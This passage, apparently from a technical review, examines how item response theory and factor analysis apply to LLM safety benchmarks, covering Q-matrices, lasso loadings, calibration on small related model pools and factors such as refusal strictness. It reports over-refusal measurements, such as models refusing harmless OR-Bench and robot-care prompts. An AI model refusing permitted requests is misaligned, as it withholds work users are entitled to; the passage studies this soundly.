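| IRTNet, 232 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| IRTNet, 512 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| IRTNet, 1,024 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| SkillEval, 100 skills | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Rotational indeterminacy explains why the dimensions did not match before alignment. If it were the only problem, alignment would have brought the correlations close to 1. IRTNet probably has more dimensions than the data can determine, since agreement after alignment falls as the number of dimensions rises. Arda's team did not test an unconstrained model with either 100 or three dimensions, so some of the gap between 0.43 and 0.96 may come from the size and design of the networks rather than the Q-matrix.

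The zeros made predictions for individual questions less accurate. On questions that neither system had seen in training, SkillEval's AUROC was 72.2 percent, 3.2 points below the largest IRTNet. But SkillEval compared models better within every benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its predicted scores correlated with the actual scores at 0.977, against 0.852 for the smallest IRTNet. This is a reasonable trade because a profile is meant to compare models.

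A mistaken Q-matrix would also fix the axes, so reproducible scores can still be wrong. Arda and colleagues checked whether mastery of a skill predicts accuracy on new questions that require it. After they controlled for overall accuracy, the average correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the assignment of questions to skills within each benchmark. After they controlled for accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks, it was only 0.02. The 100 skill scores therefore add little information to the subtask accuracies.

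Three engineers judged 780 of the skill assignments, and the majority accepted 83.6 percent. This check covers the 1s in the Q-matrix but not the 0s, since nobody looked for required skills that the matrix had left out.

Language models do not yet write Q-matrices consistently, even for simple material. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) had four models assign four skills to eleven fraction-subtraction problems, 100 times under each condition. When the models wrote the Q-matrix directly, they agreed with an expert Q-matrix on 87.7 percent of the 44 entries, disagreeing on about five. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the Q-matrix from the models' labeled solution steps, agreement was 80.9 percent and varied more between runs. Some disagreements were about definitions. For example, the expert Q-matrix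 counts 4 4/12 − 2 as requiring fraction subtraction, although solving it only involves subtracting whole numbers.

Refusal would be harder to assign than any of these skills. A language model can identify from a question's text that it requires virology, but whether other models will decline to answer depends on how their developers trained them, which the text does not show.

### Letting the data choose the zeros

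When nobody knows which loadings should be zero, the fitting procedure can look for zeros itself. The L1 penalty, or lasso, chooses the loadings that maximize

log-likelihood − λ Σ|a|,

where the sum runs over all the loadings and the analyst sets λ. Moving a loading away from zero costs λ per unit, so if the log-likelihood rises more slowly than that, the best value is exactly zero. The penalty also helps select the axes, because it is smaller for some rotations than for others. According to Cho and colleagues, Sun, Chen and others introduced this approach to MIRT in 2016 to avoid the arbitrary cutoffs that follow a rotation. It was slow, taking about 30 minutes for the first value of λ in a test of three traits and about 10 minutes for each further value. Cho's team sped it up with an approximation to the likelihood, and Shang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating L1-penalized expectation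 maximization algorithm for latent variable selection*, also set out to reduce the computation.

The lasso shrinks large loadings as well as small ones, and this bias can make it set the wrong loadings to zero. Cho and colleagues recommend an adaptive version that divides the penalty on each loading by a power of the absolute value of its initial estimate. If the power is 1, a loading first estimated at 1.5 gets a penalty of 0.67λ, and one first estimated at 0.1 gets 10λ. This works well when the true loadings are either large or zero. But a real cross-loading first estimated at −0.4 gets 2.5λ, almost four times the penalty on the large loading, and in a small pool of models it could easily be set to zero.

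Shimmura and Suzuki (2023), in *Estimation of a Simple Structure in a Multidimensional IRT Model*, go further by penalizing the products of an item's loadings, which pushes each item toward a single trait. They report that this is especially effective when there are few test-takers, as in most pools of language models. Their method makes the traits easy to interpret, but it is a poor way to find out whether WMDP questions also measure refusal, because the penalty biases the result toward finding that they don't.

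The lasso can also help with items added later. *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* treats the traits as known from the existing test, which reduces the problem to an ordinary logistic regression with a penalty. A developer could use this to check whether a new batch of knowledge questions also measures refusal, as long as the existing items already give both traits a fixed meaning.

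Li, Gibbons and Ročková express the preference for zeros as a prior distribution. Each loading comes from either a narrow "spike" around zero or a wide "slab", and the algorithm estimates which is more likely. If the two are equally likely beforehand, and the settings are those from the final stage of one of their simulations, a loading currently estimated at 0.05 has a 92 percent probability of coming from the spike, so the algorithm penalizes it heavily. A loading estimated at 0.4 almost certainly comes from the slab and gets a light penalty. A moderate cross-loading is therefore less likely to be shrunk to zero than under the adaptive lasso, as long as the data are good enough to estimate it.

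The algorithm also rotates the loadings toward a sparser table at every step, and the analyst only has to set an upper limit on the number of traits. In the simulation, Li, Gibbons and Ročková generated responses from 250 test-takers to 350 items, using five traits, and set the limit at ten. As they gradually narrowed the spike, the share of false discoveries fell from 67 percent to 0.9 percent, and the algorithm never missed a true loading. This is encouraging for safety tests, which also have more items than test-takers. But the simulated test-takers were drawn independently from one population, while many language models are variants of one another.

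### What a wrong zero does

All of these methods prefer sparse tables, and for hazardous knowledge the sparse table may be the wrong one. Suppose θR and θK are independent, and the weighted sum for every knowledge question is

0.8θK − 0.4θR,

because stricter models decline more of the questions. Harmful requests load on θR alone. An analyst who assumes one trait per item sets the −0.4 to zero, so the fitted "knowledge" trait becomes the whole weighted sum, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

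The variance of the sum is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, and its covariance with θR is −0.4. The correlation between the fitted knowledge trait and refusal strictness is therefore

−0.4 / √0.80 = −0.45.

The analyst would report that strict models tend to know less about hazardous subjects, even though the two traits are unrelated. Asking more questions of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. The error can also hide a real relationship. If the true correlation were 0.5, the covariance would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0, and the analyst would report no correlation.

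Individual profiles would be wrong too. For the strict, knowledgeable model at (2, 1), the two traits again cancel out, so the analyst would report average knowledge. An adaptive test would underestimate the model's knowledge even before the first knowledge question, because once it has placed the model's strictness at 2, the correlation of −0.45 implies a starting estimate of −0.89 for knowledge.

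Measures of fit cannot detect the mistake, because the version with one trait per item gives exactly the same probabilities as the true one. A correlation between the traits makes up for the missing cross-loading. That version also has fewer non-zero loadings, so a sparsity criterion that ignores the correlations between traits will select it.

The data become informative if the ratio between the two loadings varies from question to question. Suppose strict models often decline knowledge questions about notorious pathogens but nearly always answer those about laboratory techniques. Results on the pathogen questions will then correlate more strongly with refusals of harmful requests than the one-trait-per-item model predicts.

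Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their main analysis assumes no item loads on more than one trait, and that a benchmark's estimate would otherwise blend the traits. When they estimated the loadings freely, the benchmarks showed a similar structure, which they take as support for the assumption. But this check can detect a cross-loading only if it varies among a benchmark's items, because the free and constrained fits are equivalent when every item has the same mixture of traits. To rule out a uniform mixture, an evaluator needs items that measure knowledge without refusal, or a separate record of whether the model answered.

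### Why some loadings have to be negative

The sign of each trait must also be fixed, and a common shortcut is to require every discrimination to be positive. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a prior that does this in their separate fits for each benchmark, which is reasonable because a benchmark scores all its items in the same direction. The constraint causes problems in a joint fit, because harmful and harmless requests load on refusal strictness with opposite signs. When the team allowed negative loadings in their item-level fit, HarmBench loaded on refusal strictness at +0.92 and the hard subset of OR-Bench at −0.64.

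Suppose a harmless request has a true loading of −1.2 on strictness. Its Fisher information can be as high as 1.2² × 0.25 = 0.36. If the analyst allows only positive loadings, the estimate will be close to zero and the item will appear to contain almost no information about strictness. An adaptive test would then never select over-refusal items to measure that trait. If the analyst gives these items their own trait, the fit will return two traits with a strong negative correlation where one might have been enough. If the traits must also be uncorrelated, the model cannot represent the data, because positive loadings on independent traits never produce a negative correlation between two items.

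Reversing the score on harmless requests, so that a refusal counts as 1, solves the problem for these two kinds of item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report the effect on a composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench's hard subset. Using 25 adaptively chosen items, they reproduced the models' ranking on the composite with a correlation of 0.79 under the original scoring and 0.96 with OR-Bench reversed.

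For some combinations of benchmarks, however, reversing scores cannot make every loading positive. On WMDP, strictness lowers the score and knowledge raises it. On TruthfulQA, strictness can raise the score because "No comment" passes, and knowledge probably raises it too. With these signs, one of the four loadings is negative. Reversing a benchmark or a trait changes two signs at once, so the number of negative loadings stays odd and cannot reach zero.

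SkillEval has a similar restriction. Its network uses only non-negative weights, so more mastery of a skill can never reduce the chance of a correct answer. This makes sense for algebra, but if refusal strictness were added as a 101st skill, the network could not learn that strict models lose points on WMDP. For a safety profile, it is enough to fix the sign of one loading per trait, for example by requiring one clearly harmful request to load positively on θR, and let the data determine the other signs.

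## Estimating item parameters from a small pool of related models

An adaptive test needs each item's loadings and intercept before it can choose its first question. Analysts estimate these in a step called calibration, by running a pool of models on all the items and fitting the response formula to the results. In human testing, the pool might be several thousand people who each answer fifty questions. Data on language models usually cover few models and many questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of MMLU-Pro data covering 48 models and 12,257 questions. Extra questions help to locate each model on the trait, but they add very little information about the parameters of any one question.

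### Marginal maximum likelihood

At the start of calibration, the analyst knows neither the models' traits nor the items' parameters. Marginal maximum likelihood deals with this by averaging over the traits instead of estimating them. If x_j is a model's scored response to item j, the probability of its whole set of responses is

L = ∫ φ(θ) ∏ P_j(θ)^(x_j) (1 − P_j(θ))^(1 − x_j) dθ,

where φ is the assumed distribution of the traits across models, usually a standard normal. The analyst looks for the item parameters that maximize the sum of log L over the pool.

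The usual method is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which R. Darrell Bock and Murray Aitkin adapted to this problem in 1981. It replaces the integral with a sum over a grid of possible values of θ. Starting from a guess at the item parameters, it calculates how probable each grid point is for each model, given that model's responses. It then refits each item by a logistic regression of the responses on the grid points, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. With 15 values per trait, the grid has 3,375 points for three traits and 50,625 for four.

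A small pool makes the regression step imprecise, because each item has only one response per model. Suppose a request has a true discrimination of 1.5 and an intercept of 0, and the analyst knows every model's θ exactly. The Fisher information about the discrimination is the sum of θ²P(1 − P) over the models, which averages 0.093 per model when θ is standard normal. With 2,000 test-takers, the standard error of the estimated discrimination is 0.07. With 134 models it is 0.28, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1.

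### Variational inference

Variational inference avoids the grid. For each model, the analyst chooses a simple distribution q(θ), typically a normal one, and maximizes a lower bound on log L:

log L ≥ E_q[log P(x | θ)] − KL(q ‖ φ).

The first term is high when q puts most of its probability on trait values that make the model's responses likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as q moves away from φ. The bound is exact when q equals the distribution of θ given the responses. An extra trait adds only a few numbers to each q, whereas it would multiply the size of a grid by 15. Cho and colleagues used this approximation to speed up the lasso.

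A normal approximation q to the posterior distribution of a model's traits is often good enough for safety benchmarks, because thousands of responses leave little doubt about those traits. But faster computation does not add models to the pool, so each item's parameters remain uncertain.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) took item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and simulated responses under 18,000 conditions. They compared four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, variational inference, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many plausible sets of parameters) and a neural network. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the scalable ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when the pool of models was small or its abilities did not follow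 a normal distribution. A safety pool can easily have both problems. For example, its models may form two clusters if some developers train for strictness and others hardly do.

### The data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues

The largest calibration for safety so far is the one by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who collected responses from 192 chat models to 5,255 items. They ran each model once on each item through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. After removing items that had no valid scores or on which all models scored the same, they had 5,067 left:

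| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 |
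| OR-Bench, hard subset | Over-refusal | Language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | Text matching | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | 817 |

The multidimensional fits need complete data, which reduces the pool from 192 models to 134. Of the excluded models, 23 lacked valid responses on at least one benchmark, and judge failures left another 35 with at least one unscored item. The fits cover the 5,055 items on which the remaining models differ. A three-trait profile would also need hazardous-knowledge questions, and WMDP would add about 4,000 items without increasing the number of models.

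With four traits, each item has four loadings and an intercept, so the fit estimates about 25,000 parameters from 134 response patterns. Although there are about 677,000 responses in total, each item's five parameters depend mainly on the 134 responses to that item.

The researchers measured the resulting overfitting with five-fold cross-validation, estimating item parameters on four-fifths of the models and calculating the log-likelihood of the remaining models' responses. The log-likelihood was about 15,200 lower on held-out models than on the models used for fitting in the one-trait fit, and about 28,100 lower in the four-trait fit. The four-trait fit still predicted held-out models better overall.

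The main analysis therefore fits a separate one-trait 2PL to each benchmark, with two parameters per item. Even one-trait models can have too many parameters for this pool. Some fits with both a floor and a ceiling on each item's probability curve had a lower likelihood than fits with only a floor. The model with both includes the simpler one as a special case, so its maximum likelihood cannot be lower, and the algorithm must have failed to find the best fit.

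### Priors and the split-half check

Suppose that the 60 strictest models in a pool all decline a request, and the other 74 all comply. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Among 2,000 test-takers, a few exceptions would almost certainly keep the estimate finite. In a small pool, the analyst has to do so by placing a prior distribution on the discrimination, whose logarithm the algorithm adds to the log-likelihood.

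Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on the discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept. In their multidimensional fits, each loading has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, which allows negative loadings. An extreme loading needs strong support from the data because the prior subtracts a²/4.5 from the log-likelihood for a loading a, which is 0.5 when a = 1.5 and 8 when a = 6.

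To check whether the priors helped, they divided the pool at random into two halves and fitted the one-trait 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of it those items kept in the second. The averages over ten random splits were:

| Benchmark | Without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

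Without priors, these items looked exceptional mostly because of noise. The priors removed much of that noise, but not all. The full pool has twice as many models as each half, so its estimates should be somewhat better than these figures suggest. But random splitting puts models from the same developer in both halves, and the items might keep less of their discrimination in a pool from different developers. An analyst could test this by assigning each model family to a single half.

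The split-half results also suggest that some of the tenfold spread in fitted discriminations may be estimation error. A likelihood-ratio test rejects a single shared discrimination on each of the eight benchmarks, but the Bayesian information criterion, which at this pool size penalizes each extra parameter more than twice as heavily as Akaike's, selects the shared value on seven of them. The pool is therefore large enough to show that some items discriminate better than others, but barely large enough to identify which ones.

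### Why adaptive selection favors overestimated items

An adaptive test selects items with high information, which depends on the square of the estimated discrimination. It therefore selects some items that do discriminate well and some whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration. The more items there are to choose from, the larger the largest overestimates will be.

If all 500 requests in a bank have a true discrimination of 1.5, and calibration errors are normally distributed with the standard deviation of 0.28 from the earlier example, the 25 highest estimates will average about 2.08. At its best point, an item with that estimate appears to provide 1.08 units of information but really provides 0.56. A test that draws on these items and stops when its estimated standard error reaches 0.3 will stop after about ten of them. The true standard error will then be 0.42, and reaching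 0.3 takes twenty items.

The split-half figures suggest that the real problem is at least this large. Because information is proportional to the square of discrimination, an item that keeps 68 percent of its discrimination keeps only about 46 percent of its information, and one that keeps 76 percent keeps about 58 percent. Without priors, the same calculation gives 8 percent of the information for AdvBench and 14 percent for HarmBench. Short adaptive tests can still rank models well, because an item with overestimated discrimination may still be a good item. The overestimation affects the reported margin of error more than the ranking.

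ATLAS's random choice among the five most informative items does not solve this, because the information of all five may be overestimated. A more direct remedy is to choose items using estimates from half of the models and calculate the standard error using estimates from the other half. The errors in the two sets of estimates are independent if the halves share no model families, but both sets are less precise because each half is small. Another option is to select items by a cautiously low estimate of their discrimination, so that a high but uncertain estimate gives an item no advantage.

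### Models from the same family

Summing log L over the pool assumes that the models are independent draws from a population, which they are not. The 192 models come from 36 developers, and seven developers supplied 122 of them: Alibaba with 36, Mistral AI with 19, OpenAI with 17, Google with 16, Z.ai with 12, and Meta and DeepSeek with 11 each. Grouping the models by developer still understates the overlap, because the roster includes models from Nous Research and NVIDIA with "llama" in their names, after the Meta models they are based on, and lists GPT-4o mini both with and without a date.

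Related models also have similar results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs among the 134 models and found only 41 that a 40-item test could not distinguish on any benchmark. Of those, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer, although such pairs make up only about 7 percent of all pairs. The models in these 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. Some of this disagreement is noise. When the researchers reran some models, the median model's score changed on 25 percent of the TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8 percent on Do-Not-Answer, which has a more stable judge.

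Related models harm the item estimates mainly when they share quirks that the traits do not explain, such as declining any request that mentions a certain chemical. Similar trait levels alone do little harm. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found a pattern of shared quirks in MMLU's questions on government and politics. When they plotted estimated ability against average probability of a correct answer, the models fell into several curved bands, one made up mainly of models derived from Mistral's. Models with the same average had done well on different questions, depending on their family.

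A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Put the 134 models into families of ten, and suppose that the contributions of two family members to an item's estimate correlate at 0.5. Clustering then multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5,

so the pool carries the information of 134 / 5.5, or about 24, independent models. The standard error of the discrimination in the earlier example rises from 0.28 to 0.66. A correlation of 0.5 is a severe assumption, since it requires family members to share both their trait levels and their quirks on that item. It may be realistic for successive snapshots of one model and too high for two models that have only a developer in common.

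An analyst can get a more realistic standard error by resampling whole families instead of single models and repeating the calibration each time. This does not improve the estimates themselves. Better estimates require a pool of models with different origins, and more responses from the same models cannot replace them. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 responses per question from each model. They point out that repetition measures those models more precisely but does not widen the range of models covered.

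Their results also show that a single family can mislead, because on some benchmarks an item that behaves well within one family may behave erratically across several. They ranked six models by overall performance and flagged questions on which correctness fell as overall performance rose, by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.8 percent of questions using six Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba and 28.1 percent using a mixture of families. On MATH, however, the mixture's rate lay between those of two Qwen families.

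### What answer probabilities add

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. A yes-or-no score treats a model that gives the right option 0.95 the same as one that gives it 0.40 and each of the others 0.20. Fractional-response IRT keeps the difference. Takayama and Shimizu replace the score x with the probability q of the right option, so that each response contributes

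q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

to the quantity they maximize. If q is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log-likelihood, so one fit can combine models that reveal their probabilities with models that do not. The method treats each model's ability as an unknown to estimate along with the item parameters, instead of averaging over it.

In simulations with 100 items, adding 50 models with answer probabilities to 100 models with only yes-or-no scores made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 models with yes-or-no scores did. This is a substantial gain where models are scarce, but its size depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers chose that noise level for the simulation. Adding models with yes-or-no scores to 100 models with probabilities initially made the item estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise responses equal weight.

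The method also assumes that a model's probability for the right option equals, on average, its chance of answering correctly. This did not hold on real MMLU data. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from one leaderboard with right-or-wrong scores from another, for a total of 6,544 model entries. For the 22 models on both leaderboards, the right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates. For example, a model that always gives the right option a probability of 0.6 averages 0.6 by probability, but gets every question right when scored on its most probable option. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores in this way removed much of the gap. The extra precision doesn't correct for shared lineage, because the standard errors still assume that different models are independent.

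For a safety profile, the method suits WMDP better than requests that call for free text, which have no fixed list of options. Even on WMDP, some developers do not reveal option probabilities, and models that reason before answering have no direct equivalent. Refusal also complicates the score, because the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 over the four options. If a model gives 0.90 to the start of a refusal, 0.08 to the right option and 0.02 to the wrong ones, its fractional score is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8, but its actual reply is a refusal and earns no point. The fractional score is better evidence of hazardous knowledge, but pooling it with yes-or-no scores from other strict models means measuring knowledge in some models and a mixture of knowledge and refusal in the rest.

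## Which factors appear across safety benchmarks

A three-trait test makes sense only if models differ along those three traits. The usual way to check is factor analysis, which finds a small number of traits, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks. On capability benchmarks, a single factor reproduces most of the correlations. Safety benchmarks require at least two, and it is harder to say what those factors are than how many there are.

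### The general factor in capability tests

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding and other skills. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance. Its correlation with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model's result on one of these benchmarks predicts its results on the other nine fairly well.

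Earlier studies disagreed about how dominant this factor is. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors that together explained 82 percent of the variance in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. They named the factors comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and their leading factor accounts for about 66 percent of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

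The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on which models are in the pool. Krakauer found that this share was 92 percent on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onward. Four models are too few to establish a decline, but Krakauer is right to warn that a pool mixing old models that are bad at everything with new ones that are good at everything will produce a large general factor.

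Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed 19 reasoning tasks and found a factor that explained 72 percent of the shared variance and partly tracked the number of parameters. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences ability and ability relates to score through an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor split into two, which explained 41 and 36 percent. Kearns attributes the dominant factor to size, but a version with the S-shaped curve alone gave almost the same split, so the curve probably accounts for most of the change. A factor analysis of raw percentages can therefore exaggerate the general factor. IRT estimates are less prone to this because IRT already includes a logistic curve.

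Size may matter less for safety than for capability. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted a bifactor model to results from more than 4,000 language models on six capability benchmarks. The general factor rose steeply with size. The factor specific to instruction following hardly changed with size, but it was much higher in models with a chat template, a sign that their developers had trained them to follow instructions. Refusal also comes largely from training done after pretraining, where developers make different choices.

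### Three factors in the safety suite

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on their eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete data. One factor explains 47 percent of the variance, two explain 69 percent and three explain 77 percent. They adopt the solution with three:

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it | Correlations between them | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench's hard subset at the opposite end | 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench; −0.67 to −0.77 between these two and OR-Bench | Language models |
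| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 | Similarity to reference answers; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | String matching |

The gap between 47 and 75 percent is not conclusive, because the first factor's share of the variance depends on how many similar benchmarks a suite contains. Suppose three refusal benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.8, and five others are uncorrelated with them and with each other. The largest component explains (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 8 = 32.5 percent of the variance. Adding three more such refusal benchmarks raises this to (1 + 5 × 0.8) / 11 = 45.5 percent, although models still differ in the same ways. The signs of the correlations are better evidence. Capability benchmarks nearly always correlate positively, while OR-Bench has a strong negative correlation with HarmBench. So a higher score on even the first safety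 factor does not mean that a model is safer in general.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlate at only 0.01, so a model's strictness does not help predict its truthfulness. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65. A test could use that correlation to shorten the measurement of either one, but it may also mean that the two are a single trait.

One published correlation doesn't fit this pattern. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark belongs to the refusal strictness factor and TruthfulQA to the truthfulness factor, yet models' estimates on the two benchmarks correlate at −0.56. If each benchmark loaded only on its own factor, their correlation could be no stronger than the 0.01 correlation between the factors. Either at least one benchmark loads substantially on the other's factor, or the three-factor solution leaves much of their relationship unexplained.

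The core of the refusal factor is well supported, but complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones may not always be opposite ends of it. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that attends to patients. Models' safety violation rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.10) with their refusal rates on harmless instructions. If the two rates reflected opposite ends of a single trait, the correlation should be clearly negative. However, the harmless instructions seem to have been easy to recognize, since models refused only 11.9 percent of them on average and 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than a tenth. With so little variation, a correlation is hard to detect. The trade-off between the two rates may exist only for borderline prompts, such as those in OR-Bench's hard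 subset, which are much easier to mistake for harmful ones. If so, a test with many obvious prompts would need separate traits for refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

The name "truthfulness" is less well supported than "refusal strictness". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves list Do-Not-Answer, one of the two benchmarks behind the truthfulness factor, as a test of refusing harmful requests. TruthfulQA also loaded on a different factor in each earlier analysis. In Burnell and colleagues' data, it loaded on a reasoning factor, together with mathematics problems. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analyzed 60 models on 44 tasks and found it on a factor for following instructions in open-ended writing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) put it on a single general factor, but had to add a negative correlation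 with HellaSwag that the factor could not explain. Because the safety suite contains no capability benchmark, its results cannot show how much of the truthfulness factor is general capability.

### The two-stage method and the item-level check

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every model eight trait estimates. They then derived the three factors by factor-analyzing the correlations between those estimates, using a rotation that lets the factors correlate.

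This is equivalent to a MIRT model with eight correlated traits, one per benchmark, in which each item loads only on its own benchmark's trait. Under that assumption, the benchmarks can be fitted separately because items from one benchmark depend on the other traits only through the correlations. The second stage is a search for a simpler structure behind those correlations.

Random error in the eight estimates makes the correlations between them slightly too small. If two traits truly correlate at 0.80, and 95 percent of the variance in each estimate reflects the trait, the observed correlation is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore call their factor correlations conservative. This reasoning assumes that errors are independent between benchmarks. If two benchmarks use the same kind of judge and it makes the same mistakes on both, those mistakes can raise the correlation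 instead.

Assuming one trait per item is the larger risk. The team checked this assumption with the direct item-level fits, which leave nearly all the loadings free, and used cross-validation to compare versions with one to four uncorrelated traits. The gains are in nats, and each nat makes the data about 2.72 times as probable.

| Traits | Held-out gain from the last trait, in nats | Typical probability of a held-out response | BIC (lower is better) |
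|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.660 | 582,104 |
| 2 | 14,718 | 0.674 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 6,794 | 0.681 | 573,025 |
| 4 | 2,286 | 0.684 | 582,976 |

The third column divides the log-likelihood by the number of responses (677,370) and exponentiates the result, giving the typical probability assigned to an observed response. The gains in log-likelihood look large mainly because there are so many responses. Adding a second trait, the best-supported step, raises the typical probability by only 0.014. That increase can still matter a great deal for a profile, because the second trait may strongly affect a minority of the items and barely affect the rest.

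Like the two-stage analysis, the item-level fit indicates that one trait is not enough. It supports the number of factors better than their names, because its published loadings are for the one-trait version only. Those loadings put HarmBench and OR-Bench at opposite ends, but they do not show whether the third trait is contextual harm.

### Why the criteria disagree

Held-out likelihood improves up to four traits, although the last gain is small. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is lowest with two traits. It equals −2 log L + k ln n, where L is the likelihood on the models used for fitting, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of models. With 134 models, each parameter adds 4.90 points. Moving from two traits to three adds 5,053 loadings and raises the penalty by about 24,750, while the better fit lowers −2 log L by 22,594, so BIC rises by about 2,160 points. Akaike's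 criterion adds only 2 points per parameter, and it improves up to four traits.

BIC's choice depends partly on the number of models in the pool. The improvement in fit grows roughly in proportion to that number, while the penalty per parameter grows only with its logarithm. The third trait's held-out gain is about 51 nats per model. If each new model added only that much, about 300 similar models would be enough for BIC to select three traits. The held-out test has the same weakness as the split-half check. If related models fall on both sides of a split, a trait that mostly separates model families would appear to predict new models well.

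The two-stage analysis uses different criteria, which disagree in a similar way. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factors reproduce the correlations than a model in which the benchmarks are unrelated. It is 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, and the conventional threshold is 0.95. But the three-factor model has 21 adjustable quantities to reproduce only 28 correlations, so a high CFI is not very hard to reach. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures the remaining misfit, never falls to its conventional threshold of 0.06.

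Parallel analysis keeps a factor if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. It keeps three factors when applied to the variance that benchmarks share and two when applied to the total variance. The third factor depends mainly on the correlation of 0.58 between two benchmarks, so it is unsurprising that only one version keeps it. With only two factors, contextual harm would probably merge with refusal strictness.

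Capability studies show how much the answer can depend on the rule and the set of tests:

| Study | Tests | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 tasks | Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity | 3 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 27 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 19 reasoning tasks | Parallel analysis | 5 |
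| Maimon and colleagues | 44 tasks | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85 percent of the variance | 8 |

Krumdick and colleagues kept three factors even though the first explained almost 70 percent of the variance. Their predictions were sometimes better with two factors or with more than three. Under Maimon and colleagues' 85 percent rule, the safety suite would need at least four factors, because three explain 77 percent of the variance.

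A factor model can fit well even when its labels are wrong. When Hardy and colleagues reassigned items to benchmarks at random, flexible factor models could still fit well. Their most flexible structure had the lowest RMSEA, at 0.04, but its AUROC on held-out responses was only 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary bifactor model. For the safety suite, the conclusion that language models differ on at least two traits holds under every criterion that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report, but they say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

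### Could string matching have produced contextual harm?

The scoring method may also explain the third factor, contextual harm. The two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight that use string matching, which searches a response for set phrases such as "I cannot help with that". String matching can miss a refusal in unusual words, and it can count a response that apologizes and then complies as a refusal. Models phrase refusals differently, so the same models could gain or lose points on both benchmarks because of their wording alone.

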